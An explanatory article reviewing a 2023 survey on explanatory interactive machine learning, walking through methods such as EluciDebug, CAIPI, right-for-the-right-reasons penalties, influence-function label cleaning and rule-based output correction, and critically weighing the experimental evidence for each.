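# Stefano Teso's overview of explanations in interactive machine learning

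## The survey's argument and how it classifies the methods

*Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* is a review article by Stefano Teso, Öznur Alkan, Wolfgang Stammer and Elizabeth Daly, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in February 2023. It covers systems in which a model gives reasons for its output, a person corrects those reasons, and the model learns from the correction. Teso leads a research group at the University of Trento. According to the website of its home centre, CIMeC, the group aims to develop AI that adapts to its users by taking in explanations, instructions and preferences. When the review was published, Stammer was at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Daly at IBM Research in Dublin and Alkan at the company Optum, also in Dublin. They aimed to group the existing methods and set out the open problems, as a conceptual guide for practitioners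 rather than an exhaustive bibliography.

The article joins two fields that had mostly developed separately. Explainable AI develops methods for making a model's decisions understandable, for instance by marking the words in an email that weighed most in its classification, but the person who receives the explanation has no means of changing the model. In interactive machine learning, people not only prepare a model's data but also steer its training through repeated feedback, though often without seeing what it has learned. In active learning, the best-known form, an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples whose labels look most useful (often those on which the model is least certain), a person labels them, and the model is retrained before the algorithm picks again. This reduces the number of labels needed, but the person doesn't find out what the model has learned from them.

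### EluciDebug

Teso and colleagues base their argument on EluciDebug, a prototype email sorter. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues describe it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). They designed it for users like Alice, a fictional engineer who wants an email from her colleague Bob to go in the sports folder if it mentions hockey and in the project folder if it is about their work. She has too few messages from Bob to train a classifier by example, and the hockey season may be over before she has enough.

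The user sees a list of messages with a predicted folder and a confidence for each. For the selected message, a word cloud shows which words influenced the prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence and a colour for the folder each word supports. A bar chart below it compares the sizes of the folders, because the classifier is also more likely to predict the larger folder. A separate panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. The user can add or delete words there and drag the bars up or down.

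The bars correspond to quantities in a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that scores a folder *c* for a message *d* as

$$P(c \mid d) \propto P(c)\prod_n P(w_n \mid c)^{f_n}$$

where P(c) is the folder's share of the training messages and f_n is the number of times word w_n occurs in the message. The classifier estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

$$P(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

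F_nc is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. p_nc is a small extra count, normally 1, which stops a word that has never appeared in the folder from making the whole product zero. Dragging a bar changes p_nc. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur twenty times in total in the hockey folder, including "goalie" once. The estimated probability of "goalie" is (1 + 1)/(10 + 20), or about 0.07. If the user raises its extra count to 7, the estimate becomes 8/36, or about 0.22, just as if the word had occurred six more times in the folder. EluciDebug rescales the extra count as newly labelled messages come in, so that the edit keeps its effect.

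Relabelling a message is much less precise than raising the weight of a word such as "hockey", which lets Alice state the reason for her correction. When she moves a misfiled note from Bob into the sports folder, every word in it that the classifier uses gains some weight for sports, possibly including Bob's name. She has to hope that the classifier learns to rely on the topic and not the sender.

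Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with little or no programming experience, who had half an hour to teach it to separate hockey messages from baseball messages. The prototype started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The 37 people in the control group saw no explanations and could only label messages. They labelled 182 on average. The 40 people with the full version labelled 47 on average and made about 61 changes to words. Their classifiers had a higher average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1), at 0.85 against 0.77.

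That result depends on how many words the classifier may use. EluciDebug starts with only ten to keep the display readable, and the control group could not add any. When Kulesza and colleagues repeated the analysis with every word in the labelled messages, the order reversed, with 0.94 for the people who had only labelled and 0.87 for those with the full version. The full version remained more efficient per action, and the control group was never ahead after an equal number of actions. But where labels are quick to give, many labels can work better than a smaller number of targeted corrections.

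Teso and colleagues take eight design principles from the same line of work. The exchange should be iterative. Explanations should be sound (no simpler than the model they describe), complete, and something the user can act on, but they should not overwhelm the user. Changes should be easy to undo, and the system should always honour feedback and show the effect of each change. Teso and colleagues credit the list to a 2010 paper by Kulesza's group, although Kulesza and colleagues write that their 2010 proposal contained no principles and supply them in the 2015 paper. Teso and colleagues concede that the principles conflict and that no general method yet satisfies all eight. EluciDebug's limit of ten words is a small example of the conflict, since it avoids overwhelming the user but also held back the classifier.

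### From understanding to supervision

The survey argues that people who see why a model makes its decisions understand it better, so they notice faults that accuracy figures don't reveal and can aim their feedback at them. One such fault is reliance on a confounder, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. The survey's example is a watermark that happens to appear on images of one class. It also argues that feedback in the form of an explanation carries more information than a label, because a label doesn't specify which of the example's many features justify it.

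Results from EluciDebug support the first step reasonably well. On a test of how the classifier worked, users of the full version averaged 15.8 out of 24, against 10.4 for the control group. Nearly all of the gain came from questions about words. On questions about folder size, which the interface also explained, users of the full version averaged 1.8 out of 8, so showing users an explanation does not guarantee that they will understand it.

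The evidence that understanding leads to better feedback is weaker. Kulesza and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.28 between people's test scores and the quality of their classifiers. But the correlation pools two groups that differed in more than understanding, since one had both explanations and word controls and the other had neither. People with word controls and no explanations might have done nearly as well, but the experiment did not include such a group.

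The practical case for corrected explanations depends on the last step. Giving one takes extra effort, which can be worthwhile if it is as useful as many labels.

### Do explanations save labels?

Teso and colleagues write that "a handful of explanations are oftentimes worth many labels", and that explanations substantially reduce the number of examples a model needs. The same sentence appears in the October 2022 preprint, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022). Before publication, the four changed their statement that explanations help users calibrate their trust to say that explanations may help, but they kept the claim about labels.

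For that claim they cite *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which did not measure any saving in labels. Camburu and colleagues took a standard collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and paid crowd workers to write a reason for each label. One reads: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." They then trained one network on the labels alone and another on the labels and explanations together. Accuracy was practically the same, at 84.01% without explanations and 83.96% with them. They used about half a million explanations, far more than a handful, and did not train on smaller samples to see whether explanations could stand in for missing labels.

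Camburu and colleagues did find some benefit of another kind when they reused the networks' internal representations of sentences on ten other language tasks. The version trained with explanations did significantly better on four tasks and significantly worse on one. This is some evidence that explanations enrich what a model learns, which is a weaker claim than the survey's.

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, tested directly whether explanations can reduce the amount of training data needed. They designed a task in which they could control what an explanation reveals. Each input is a string of twenty integers, and the answer depends on whether one particular integer occurs more often than another. The strings fall into 500 groups, and the two integers to compare differ between groups. An explanation gives the relevant integers for a group, and a retrieval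 system finds explanations from the training data and adds them to the input of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Without explanations, accuracy stayed below 65% with 5,000 training strings and reached 87% with 50,000. Adding explanations to the 5,000 strings raised accuracy above 98%, a larger gain than from using ten times as many strings.

On real data, Hase and Bansal found no statistically significant gain from the method at any size of training set. They tested it on e-SNLI and on two collections, TACRED and SemEval, in which the task is to identify the relation between two things named in a sentence. TACRED and SemEval come close to a literal test of the survey's phrase, since only 169 and 203 of their examples carry explanations. Adding labels helped more on TACRED, where doubling the plain data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by a significant 1.28 points.

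Hase and Bansal explain the contrast by six conditions. The explanation must help the model infer something that it would not readily infer from the input alone. It must also be relevant to other examples, some easily computed feature must link it to them, and the model must be able to interpret it. Finally, the classifier and the retrieval system must each be good enough for the other to learn from it. The artificial task met these conditions by design. In a test relevant to confounders, the right pair of integers and a distracting pair always agreed in the training data, and explanations naming the right pair did not lead the model to rely on it. However, Hase and Bansal supplied explanations as extra input, while most of the methods in the survey use them in other ways, so this result suggests that those methods might fail in the same way but does not show that they do.

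More favourable evidence comes from small sets of images. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) gave an image classifier a label for each picture and a box around the part that justifies the label. Their training alternates between improving the predictions and pushing the features that the network extracts from the whole image towards those it extracts when everything outside the box is blacked out. They trained the network on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested it on bare triangles and circles to see whether it had learned the intended rule.

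| Training images (equal classes) | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.587 | 0.772 |
| 100 | 0.623 | 0.813 |
| 500 | 0.764 | 0.890 |
| 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.916 |

*Average accuracy of 30 networks on triangles and circles, from Tao and Shokri.*

A hundred explained images did better than 500 with labels alone, so explanations cut the number of images needed by at least a factor of five. Tao and Shokri also explained only the ten foxes in a training set of 100 images. Accuracy rose from 0.573 to 0.642, a real gain from ten boxes, though 500 unexplained images with the same imbalance gave 0.731. The results depended heavily on how the explanations were used. An older technique, which penalises a network for relying on the wrong pixels and which several methods in the survey share, rarely beat labels alone in their tests. The tasks were also tiny, with two classes and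 a rule that fits in one box.

A person can now give a language model explanations without training it, by placing a few explained examples in the prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested prompts containing six worked examples, with and without explanations, on six benchmarks and four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model, none of them near the current frontier). Explanations often helped on the classification tasks, and those written by another language model helped most. Average accuracy rose from 0.587 to as much as 0.814 in recognising sarcasm, and from 0.671 to 0.916 in evaluating logical expressions.

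The explanations that matter for the survey's argument, though, are the ones people write, and these barely changed average accuracy on the two benchmarks that include them. On e-SNLI, accuracy was 0.726 with human explanations and 0.724 without; on ECQA, a test of common sense, it was 0.773 with them and 0.791 without. Some of the larger gains on other tasks may also owe little to the content of the examples. The prompts with explanations also instruct the model to write its own, and telling the models to reason step by step, with no examples, gave an accuracy of 0.752 on sarcasm and 0.806 on logical expressions. To test whether content mattered, Dhaini and colleagues attached explanations to the wrong examples. With human explanations, this lowered accuracy by about 11 points on e-SNLI but did not lower it on ECQA.

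"Oftentimes" is therefore too strong. Explanations can replace many labels when data are scarce, the explanation clarifies something the labels leave ambiguous, and the training method can use it. Explanations are less likely to add such information for large models that have already learned much about a task. Hase and Bansal expected this in 2021, though they also expected better models to make better use of the explanations they receive. This doesn't rule out the other reason for correcting explanations, which is to change what a model relies on when it already predicts the right labels.

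### Four dimensions, three goals

Teso and colleagues classify the methods along four dimensions, one of which is the goal. In *learning*, a person helps to train a model from scratch, usually by answering the system's questions, and the answers may be imperfect. In *debugging*, people use explanations of a misbehaving, typically opaque model both to find a fault and to correct it. In *editing*, a domain expert inspects and changes a model that is already at least partly trained, and the expert is generally assumed to be right.

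The survey also classifies methods by type of explanation, and illustrates the four types with a loan application. An input attribution scores how much each input variable, such as job, salary or age, mattered to the prediction. An example attribution names the training examples that contributed most to the prediction, such as an earlier application that the lender approved. A concept attribution scores human-level concepts, such as whether the applicant is a professional. These three are local explanations, which each explain the prediction for one input. Rules, such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24", are global explanations, which describe how the model behaves across all inputs, usually as an approximation.

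The remaining dimensions are the type of feedback and the incorporation strategy, or how the feedback enters the model. A user may adjust a weight, mark an input as irrelevant, rewrite a rule or supply a counterexample. The system may then change the training data, add a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), impose a hard constraint, edit the parameters directly or correct the outputs afterwards. Adding a loss term is the most common strategy, listed in ten of the 22 rows in the survey's table of methods, while changing the training data is listed in six.

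| Goal | Input attributions | Example attributions | Concept attributions | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Debugging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Editing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

*Rows in the table of methods by Teso and colleagues, counted by goal and type of explanation.*

As the survey presents it, the field is mostly about repairing models. Teso and colleagues observe that a method's goal and its type of explanation are tightly correlated, so they arrange their chapters by explanation alone. The counts support this correlation for editing, which always uses rules, and for learning, though only two methods have that goal. Debugging shows no such pattern, since its fifteen rows are spread almost evenly over the four types of explanation.

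The classification fits imperfectly in several places. Concept attributions are local by definition, and the table marks them as local, but the survey covers them in a separate chapter from local explanations. The separation makes sense because concepts differ from other explanations in vocabulary, not scope. A pixel and a concept such as "has wheels" can both explain a single prediction, but only the concept is in terms a person would use. The survey's list of four types mixes scope and vocabulary, which are separate questions.

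Some methods also change category between the table and the text. ALICE, which asks a person to describe in words how two easily confused classes differ, is listed under example attributions in the table but under input attributions in the text. It fits neither category very well, since the person is describing classes rather than correcting the model's explanation of a prediction. FIND, which lets a user switch off features inside a text classifier, is a global, rule-based method in the table, but the text discusses it in the chapter on local explanations. Its placement varies because it combines many local explanations into a nearly global picture of what each internal feature responds to. However, it contains no rules, so the "rule-based" label doesn't fit.

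Even EluciDebug does not fit its category well. Teso and colleagues classify it as debugging with local input attributions, but its classifier is transparent and its user changes the weights by hand, which matches their definition of editing. The word cloud for a single message is a local explanation, but the user cannot change it. Users make corrections in a separate panel that lists every word the classifier uses and so describes the whole model.

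## Correcting the reasons for a single prediction

EluciDebug's users could change the classifier directly because each word had its own weight. The weights of a deep network have no such individual meaning, so researchers who want to correct a network start from its explanation of a single prediction, ask a person what is wrong with the explanation, and convert the answer into something the network can train on. Afterwards, it is not always clear whether the network has stopped relying on a feature or the feature has only disappeared from its explanations.

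Most of these methods use input attributions, computed with one of three techniques. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. GradCAM uses gradients in the last convolutional layer of an image network and gives a coarser map of important regions. LIME works without access to the model's internals. It switches randomly chosen parts of the input on and off, records the predictions, and fits a small linear model to them. The linear model's weights serve as the attribution. Because the choice of parts is random, two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction.

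### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced both the idea of explanatory interactive learning (XIL) and its first algorithm, CAIPI. Teso and colleagues illustrate it with a husky that a model takes for a wolf:

1. The algorithm picks an unlabelled picture, typically one on which the model is uncertain. It shows a husky in the snow.
2. The model predicts "wolf".
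3. The explainer highlights the snow, which happens to accompany wolves in the training pictures.
4. The user changes the label to "husky" and marks the snow as irrelevant.
5. CAIPI makes a few copies of the picture, fills the snowy area with random values and labels each copy "husky".
6. It adds the picture and the copies to the training data, retrains the model and picks the next picture.

The copies work because they share a label but differ in the snow. Suppose the model is linear, with weights *w*, and two copies x̄ and x̄′ both lie exactly on its margin, the line that training examples of a class must not cross. They then have the same score, so

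$$\langle w, \bar{x} - \bar{x}' \rangle = 0$$

The copies differ only in the snow, so with enough random copies the equation can hold for all of them only if the weights on the snow are close to zero.

The husky is an odd example, because in the original CAIPI the user does not correct the explanation of a wrong prediction. Teso and Kersting ask only for the right label in that case, although they note that the explanation must be wrong too. They ask the user to mark irrelevant parts when the model is "right for the wrong reasons", as when it recognises a wolf by the snow around it. An error lowers measured accuracy, and its corrected label is some evidence against the faulty rule. But the wolf in the snow counts as a success, and confirming its label only strengthens the link between snow and wolves. The survey describes a looser version, in which the user may correct the explanation of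 any prediction.

Early in training, the explanations may be too poor to be useful. In a longer version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Teso and Kersting warn that such explanations can draw the user's attention to irrelevant details, and suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

To test the synthetic copies, Teso and Kersting used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a 4×4-pixel patch to a random corner of each picture. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. A small neural network trained on labels alone classified 97.8% of the training pictures correctly but only 48.2% of the test pictures. Adding one copy of each training picture, with the patch randomised, raised test accuracy to 82.1%. Adding five copies raised it to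 85.8%, about the same as the 85.3% from penalising the network's gradients at the patch.

These figures are strong evidence that randomised copies can remove a known confounder, but the experiment did not test the interactive loop. The corrections covered every training picture, so nobody had to find the patch in an explanation. Apart from a questionnaire on trust, all the experiments in the paper used a simulated annotator who was always right.

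Another experiment did run the loop, on 5×5 pictures that could be classified by either of two rules. One rule was that the four corners had the same colour, and the other was that the three top middle pixels all had different colours. Every picture satisfied both rules or neither, so only the corrections could show which rule was intended. Teso and Kersting tried two versions of a support vector machine, a linear classifier. The corrections had little effect on the version that penalises the squares of its weights, which tends to spread the weight over many features. The other version penalises the absolute size of the weights, which favours rules with few features, and it moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported. A correction therefore helps only if the model can represent the intended rule and its training favours rules of that kind.

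### Penalising the wrong reasons

Synthetic copies take up storage and lengthen training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already proposed an alternative, which puts the correction into the loss:

$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\, a_{nd}\right)^2$$

A_nd is 1 if a person has marked input *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, a_nd is the attribution to that input, and λ sets how much the correction counts. Ross and colleagues use the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, as the attribution. They also add the usual penalty on large weights.

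A classifier with two features shows the effect. Let x₁ be 1 for an animal shaped like a wolf and −1 for one shaped like a husky, and let x₂ be 1 if there is snow and 0 otherwise. The score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the probability of "wolf" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The training picture shows a wolf in the snow, and the user has marked the snow as irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the gradient of the score as the attribution, so the snow's attribution is w₂.

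| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 | w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the wolf in the snow | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction error | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 | 0 |
| Total loss | 0.918 | 0.018 |
| Probability of "wolf" for a husky in the snow | 0.88 | 0.02 |

*A worked example of the loss for two sets of weights.*

Both sets of weights fit the label equally well, so the label alone doesn't determine which set training produces. The penalty favours the set that also classifies the husky correctly.

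Choosing λ is difficult because the usual method, trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, relies on data that normally contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error. Far beyond that point, the prediction error hardly counts and the model does no better than guessing. On handwritten digits with planted patches, their network's test accuracy was 55% without corrections and 96% with the patches marked, which matched its accuracy on ordinary digits. On the coloured pictures that Teso and Kersting later borrowed, 50 marked examples, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training step included some of them.

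The penalty pushes weight off the snow but doesn't control where it goes. If pine trees also appear with wolves and nobody has marked them, a model can rely on the trees without being penalized. *Taking a HINT* (2019) addresses this by marking what is relevant and rewarding attribution there. In its examples, from systems that caption pictures or answer questions about them, attributions fall on more appropriate regions after training. Ross and colleagues had decided against rewards because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant input should be, and for a confident prediction it should often be small.

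Researchers disagree about whether it is easier to state the right reason for a prediction or to identify a wrong one. Tao and Shokri argue that stating the right reason is much easier than listing every mistake a model might make. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, think that people generally find it easier to identify a wrong reason. The two views fit different situations. Tao and Shokri are considering people who annotate data before training, when nobody knows what the model will get wrong. In an interactive loop, the explanation has already shown that the model relied on the snow, so the user only has to reject that reason.

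### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of these methods, testing six with simulated feedback. Three apply the penalty of Ross and colleagues to different attributions: RRR to gradients, RRR-G to GradCAM, and RBR to a measure based on influence functions. CDEP also uses a penalty, but it separates a region's contribution to the output from that of everything else. HINT rewards attribution to the relevant region, and CE is CAIPI's method of training on synthetic copies. The networks are small or old by today's standards, so the results are useful for understanding the methods but not for judging current performance.

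| Method | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: patch pixels highlighted by LIME | Clothing: change in accuracy with arbitrary feedback | Skin lesions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 58.3% | 57.6% | – | 88.4% |
| RRR | 89.4% | 27.4% | +1.4 | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | 78.6% | 38.1% | +7.9 | 88.4% |
| RBR | 87.6% | 34.9% | −37.3 | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 76.7% | 40.2% | +12.2 | 87.9% |
| HINT | 58.2% | 51.4% | −3.2 | 87.7% |
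| CE | 87.7% | 31.1% | −1.2 | 87.5% |

*Results of Friedrich and colleagues. The clothing pictures are DecoyFMNIST, which has planted patches like those in the CAIPI test. Changes are in percentage points.*

RRR's 89.4% test accuracy is the best evidence that a network learned from a correction. The shade of the patch is random in the test pictures, so a network that still relied on it would be less accurate. The same kind of network reaches 89.1% on clothing pictures without patches.

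HINT's failure on the clothing may show that rewarding the right reason does not displace a wrong one, but unstable training may explain it equally well. In the same benchmark, HINT raised accuracy on the digits from 78.9% to 96.6%. On the clothing, it gained 21 points when Friedrich and colleagues marked only part of the relevant region, and nothing when they marked all of it. They also set λ to 0.1 for the clothing and 1,000 for the digits.

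Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the patch each explainer still highlighted after training. With RRR, the share of the patch's pixels with above-average attribution fell from 25.0% to zero under gradients. That is weak evidence on its own, because RRR's training minimises those gradients. LIME was not used in training, and its figure fell only from 57.6% to 27.4%. The remainder could reflect the network's continued use of the patch, errors in LIME's explanations, or both, which is an instance of the general problem of faithfulness.

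The skin-lesion pictures, which the network must classify as benign or malignant, are a harder test because their confounder, coloured patches next to some lesions, was already in the data. No method improved accuracy, although RRR-G reduced the share of the patches that GradCAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%. Friedrich and colleagues take such reductions as proof that the methods are useful, but their supplementary results suggest that the network still relied on the patches. Without feedback, it scored 93.0% on a test set whose benign pictures contained patches and 88.4% on one without patches, a gap of 4.6 points. After training with RRR-G the gap was still 3.9 points, and with RRR it grew to 6.1. Pictures with patches may be easier for other reasons, but if the network had stopped using the patches, the gap should have shrunk much more. The corrected explanations did reveal that the network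 also relied on dark corners in the pictures, a confounder nobody had looked for.

To check whether the content of the feedback mattered, Friedrich and colleagues marked arbitrary regions that contained neither the patch nor the object. Such feedback should leave accuracy unchanged. On the digits, however, CDEP gained 17.8 points from this meaningless feedback and 18.2 from correct feedback, so its improvement there is not evidence that the correction worked. RBR's accuracy collapsed instead. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a similar check, a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects synthetic pictures by chance. This helps to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having more data.

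Incomplete feedback is a more realistic fault. Friedrich and colleagues report that marking half of the patch was nearly as good as marking all of it. This is true of most methods on the digits but less so on the clothing, where RRR gained 24.2 points instead of 31.1, and CE only 3.4 instead of 29.4. The half of the patch left in CE's copies still predicts the class. CE also needed considerably more corrections than RRR, which overcame the confounder with a few dozen. This supports the survey's argument that interactive correction takes less work than annotating a whole data set, though the corrections were sampled at random and no person had to find the fault.

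Finally, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on the confounded pictures for 50 rounds before introducing the feedback. All the methods except CDEP and RBR recovered, so a user does not have to restart from an untrained model.

### Bias in gender classification

A planted patch helps a model predict the label only in the training data, but many confounders also occur outside it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes between misleading correlations created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature on one class of pictures, and those that hold in the world, such as the water behind most waterbirds. A model that learns to ignore the water may become less accurate on ordinary pictures.

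Gender stereotypes are a case of this kind. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections can make a classifier rely on the person rather than the surroundings. They took 1,830 photographs of single people from COCO, a standard collection with exact outlines of the objects in each picture, and labelled half as male and half as female. To simulate a user's corrections, they marked everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. They tested CAIPI, RRR and a combination of the two in 22 settings, with five pictures per round. The pictures were either ones for which the network's predictions were uncertain or ones it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence.

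| Setting | Accuracy | Share of attribution on the background | Women's share of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 74.58% | 74% | 53.8% |
| CAIPI, uncertain pictures, 1 copy | 75.42% | 70% | 52.8% |
| CAIPI, confident pictures, 5 copies | 66.10% | 58% | 52.0% |
| RRR, confident pictures | 71.12% | 67% | 52.6% |
| Combination, confident pictures, 1 copy | 73.32% | 51% | 52.9% |

*Selected results of Satriani and colleagues, with GradCAM as the explainer.*

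The best accuracy is less than one point above the baseline, or about two pictures in a test set of 257, and only one other setting beat the baseline. The combination did better on attribution, reducing the share on the background by 23 points while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean the corrections failed. The test photographs come from the same collection, so the background probably still helps to guess the label, and a network that ignores it loses that help.

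The evidence for greater fairness is weaker. Satriani and colleagues give the third row as an example of more balanced errors, but the error rate in that row rose from 25.4% to 33.9%. Women's share of the mistakes fell slightly, but the total number of mistakes grew, so the network misclassified more women than before. The outlines also include clothing, so the simulated user never objected to a prediction based on clothes.

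Pictures the model classified with high confidence generally led to better attributions than uncertain ones, the opposite of what active learning would suggest. This fits the distinction between wrong predictions and correct predictions made for the wrong reasons, since a model that relies on a confounder can be both confident and correct.

### Correcting the examples behind a prediction

Particular training examples can also cause a wrong prediction. In the survey's illustration, a model misclassifies a husky because someone labelled a similar husky in the training data as a wolf. Marking pixels would not help, because the error is in the label of another picture.

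The direct way to find such an example is to remove each one in turn, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, which takes far too long for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. The influence of a training example z_k on the loss for another example z is

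$$I(z_k, z) = -\nabla \ell(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_k)$$

The last term is the direction in which z_k pulls the model's parameters. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, determines how far the parameters move, and the first term converts that movement into a change in the loss for z. A positive value means that giving z_k more weight in training would make the model fit z worse.

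*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) uses influence functions to correct BERT, a language model, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The system finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and a person judges whether that influence is justified. HILDIF then gives the relevant examples more weight by adding versions of them with some words replaced by synonyms. The paper reports that the models relied less on superficial patterns and generalised better. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the human judgement, because *FastIF* (2020), which introduced the fast approximation that HILDIF uses, reports that further training on influential examples raised accuracy by 2.5% on HANS, a test designed to expose such patterns. Comparing the human with a random teacher would be useful here too.

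*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a method that corrects the labels themselves. It handles data that arrive one example at a time, with labels that may be wrong. For each new example, CINCER subtracts the probability the model gives to the supplied label from the probability it gives to its own prediction. If a digit is labelled "1" and the model gives 0.7 to "7" and 0.1 to "1", the difference is 0.6. CINCER flags the label as possibly wrong when the difference exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in the experiments.

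Earlier systems had the user check only the new digit. But the model may flag a correct label as suspicious because of an old mistake in its training data. CINCER therefore searches the digits already labelled "7" for the one with the greatest influence against the new label, and shows it beside the new digit. If the old digit is a 7, the new label is probably wrong. If it is a mislabelled 1, the user can correct it and leave the new label alone.

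Standard influence functions were too unstable for this search. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a neural network, and wrong labels distort H further. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues replaced H with the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature that is more stable away from a minimum, and computed it only for the network's last layer.

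They tested CINCER on five data sets, including digits, news posts and medical records, after corrupting 20% of the training labels at random. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than two alternatives, one that questioned only new examples and one that deleted a suspect old example without relabelling it. All three methods asked a similar number of questions, so the gain came from asking better ones. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the other methods, and about 95% of its questions involved at least one wrong label. Its classifiers were also more accurate on clean test data.

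These results are more convincing than most of those for input attributions, because correcting a label improves the data whether or not the explanation was faithful. However, the user still provides only a label, and the explanation helps find which label to check. Random errors are also an easy case. If annotators instead regularly confuse the same two classes, many wrong labels support each other, and correcting one at a time may change little. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues suggest that CINCER would then have to find and correct whole groups of examples.

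## Correcting a model's rules and concepts

Each correction in the CAIPI loop concerns one prediction. A user who has marked the snow behind one husky as irrelevant doesn't know whether the model also relies on the grass behind sheep, and can only find out by looking at more pictures. Teso and colleagues point out that people find it hard to combine many separate explanations into a view of the whole model. Active learning adds to the problem because it tends to skip cases where the model is confident and wrong.

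Teso and colleagues describe two systems that let users correct a model's overall behaviour. FIND uses the whole training set to show which words and phrases best characterise each internal feature of a text classifier. If a spam filter has a feature that responds mainly to the word "love", the user can disable it for all messages at once. XGL shows the user rules that summarise the whole model. The user replies with counterexamples, which XGL adds to the training data. Because a person picks these examples, they can reveal errors even where the model is confident.

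### One edit, two methods

Rules can be the model itself or a surrogate, which is a readable stand-in for a more complex model. To build a surrogate, a developer trains a small set of if-then rules to reproduce the complex model's predictions. More rules give a closer copy but are harder to read. Rules are attractive for correction because changing one condition affects every case it covers.

In the example of Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, a lender approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The lender then lowers the age limit to 26. The model learned from old decisions, so it goes on rejecting people between the two limits, and it may take months to collect enough new decisions for retraining. Their method, Overlay, leaves the model alone and adjusts its outputs. For a 28-year-old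 who meets the other two conditions, it works as follows:

1. The model rejects the application.
2. Overlay finds that the applicant satisfies the edited rule but not the original one, and that the edited rule gives a different answer from the model.
3. It changes the age to 31 in a copy of the application, just past the old limit, and runs the model on the copy.
4. If the model approves the copy, Overlay approves the applicant. If not, something other than age caused the rejection, such as large debts, and the rejection stands.

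Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. They also offer a hard constraint, which approves the applicant whatever the model predicts for the copy. It is meant for cases such as legal requirements.

Daly and colleagues tested Overlay with logistic regression on four standard data sets. The soft version usually improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than the hard one. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the right answer. In another test, the model started with 2% of the data and Overlay never retrained it. Active learning, which requested ten labels at a time and did retrain the model, soon overtook the soft version, but the hard version soon overtook active learning. They conclude that rules can improve performance more than labels do. However, the comparison gives rules an advantage, because the simulated user took its corrections from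 rules learned on the complete data set, including the test examples. Those rules reflected many labels that active learning had not yet acquired.

The soft version fails when the edited rule is too different from what the model has learned, because step 4 still relies on the model's predictions. Moving an applicant's age past 30 only helps if the model treats people over 30 differently. If the model has learned nothing like the edited rule, it makes the same prediction for the copy as for the original.

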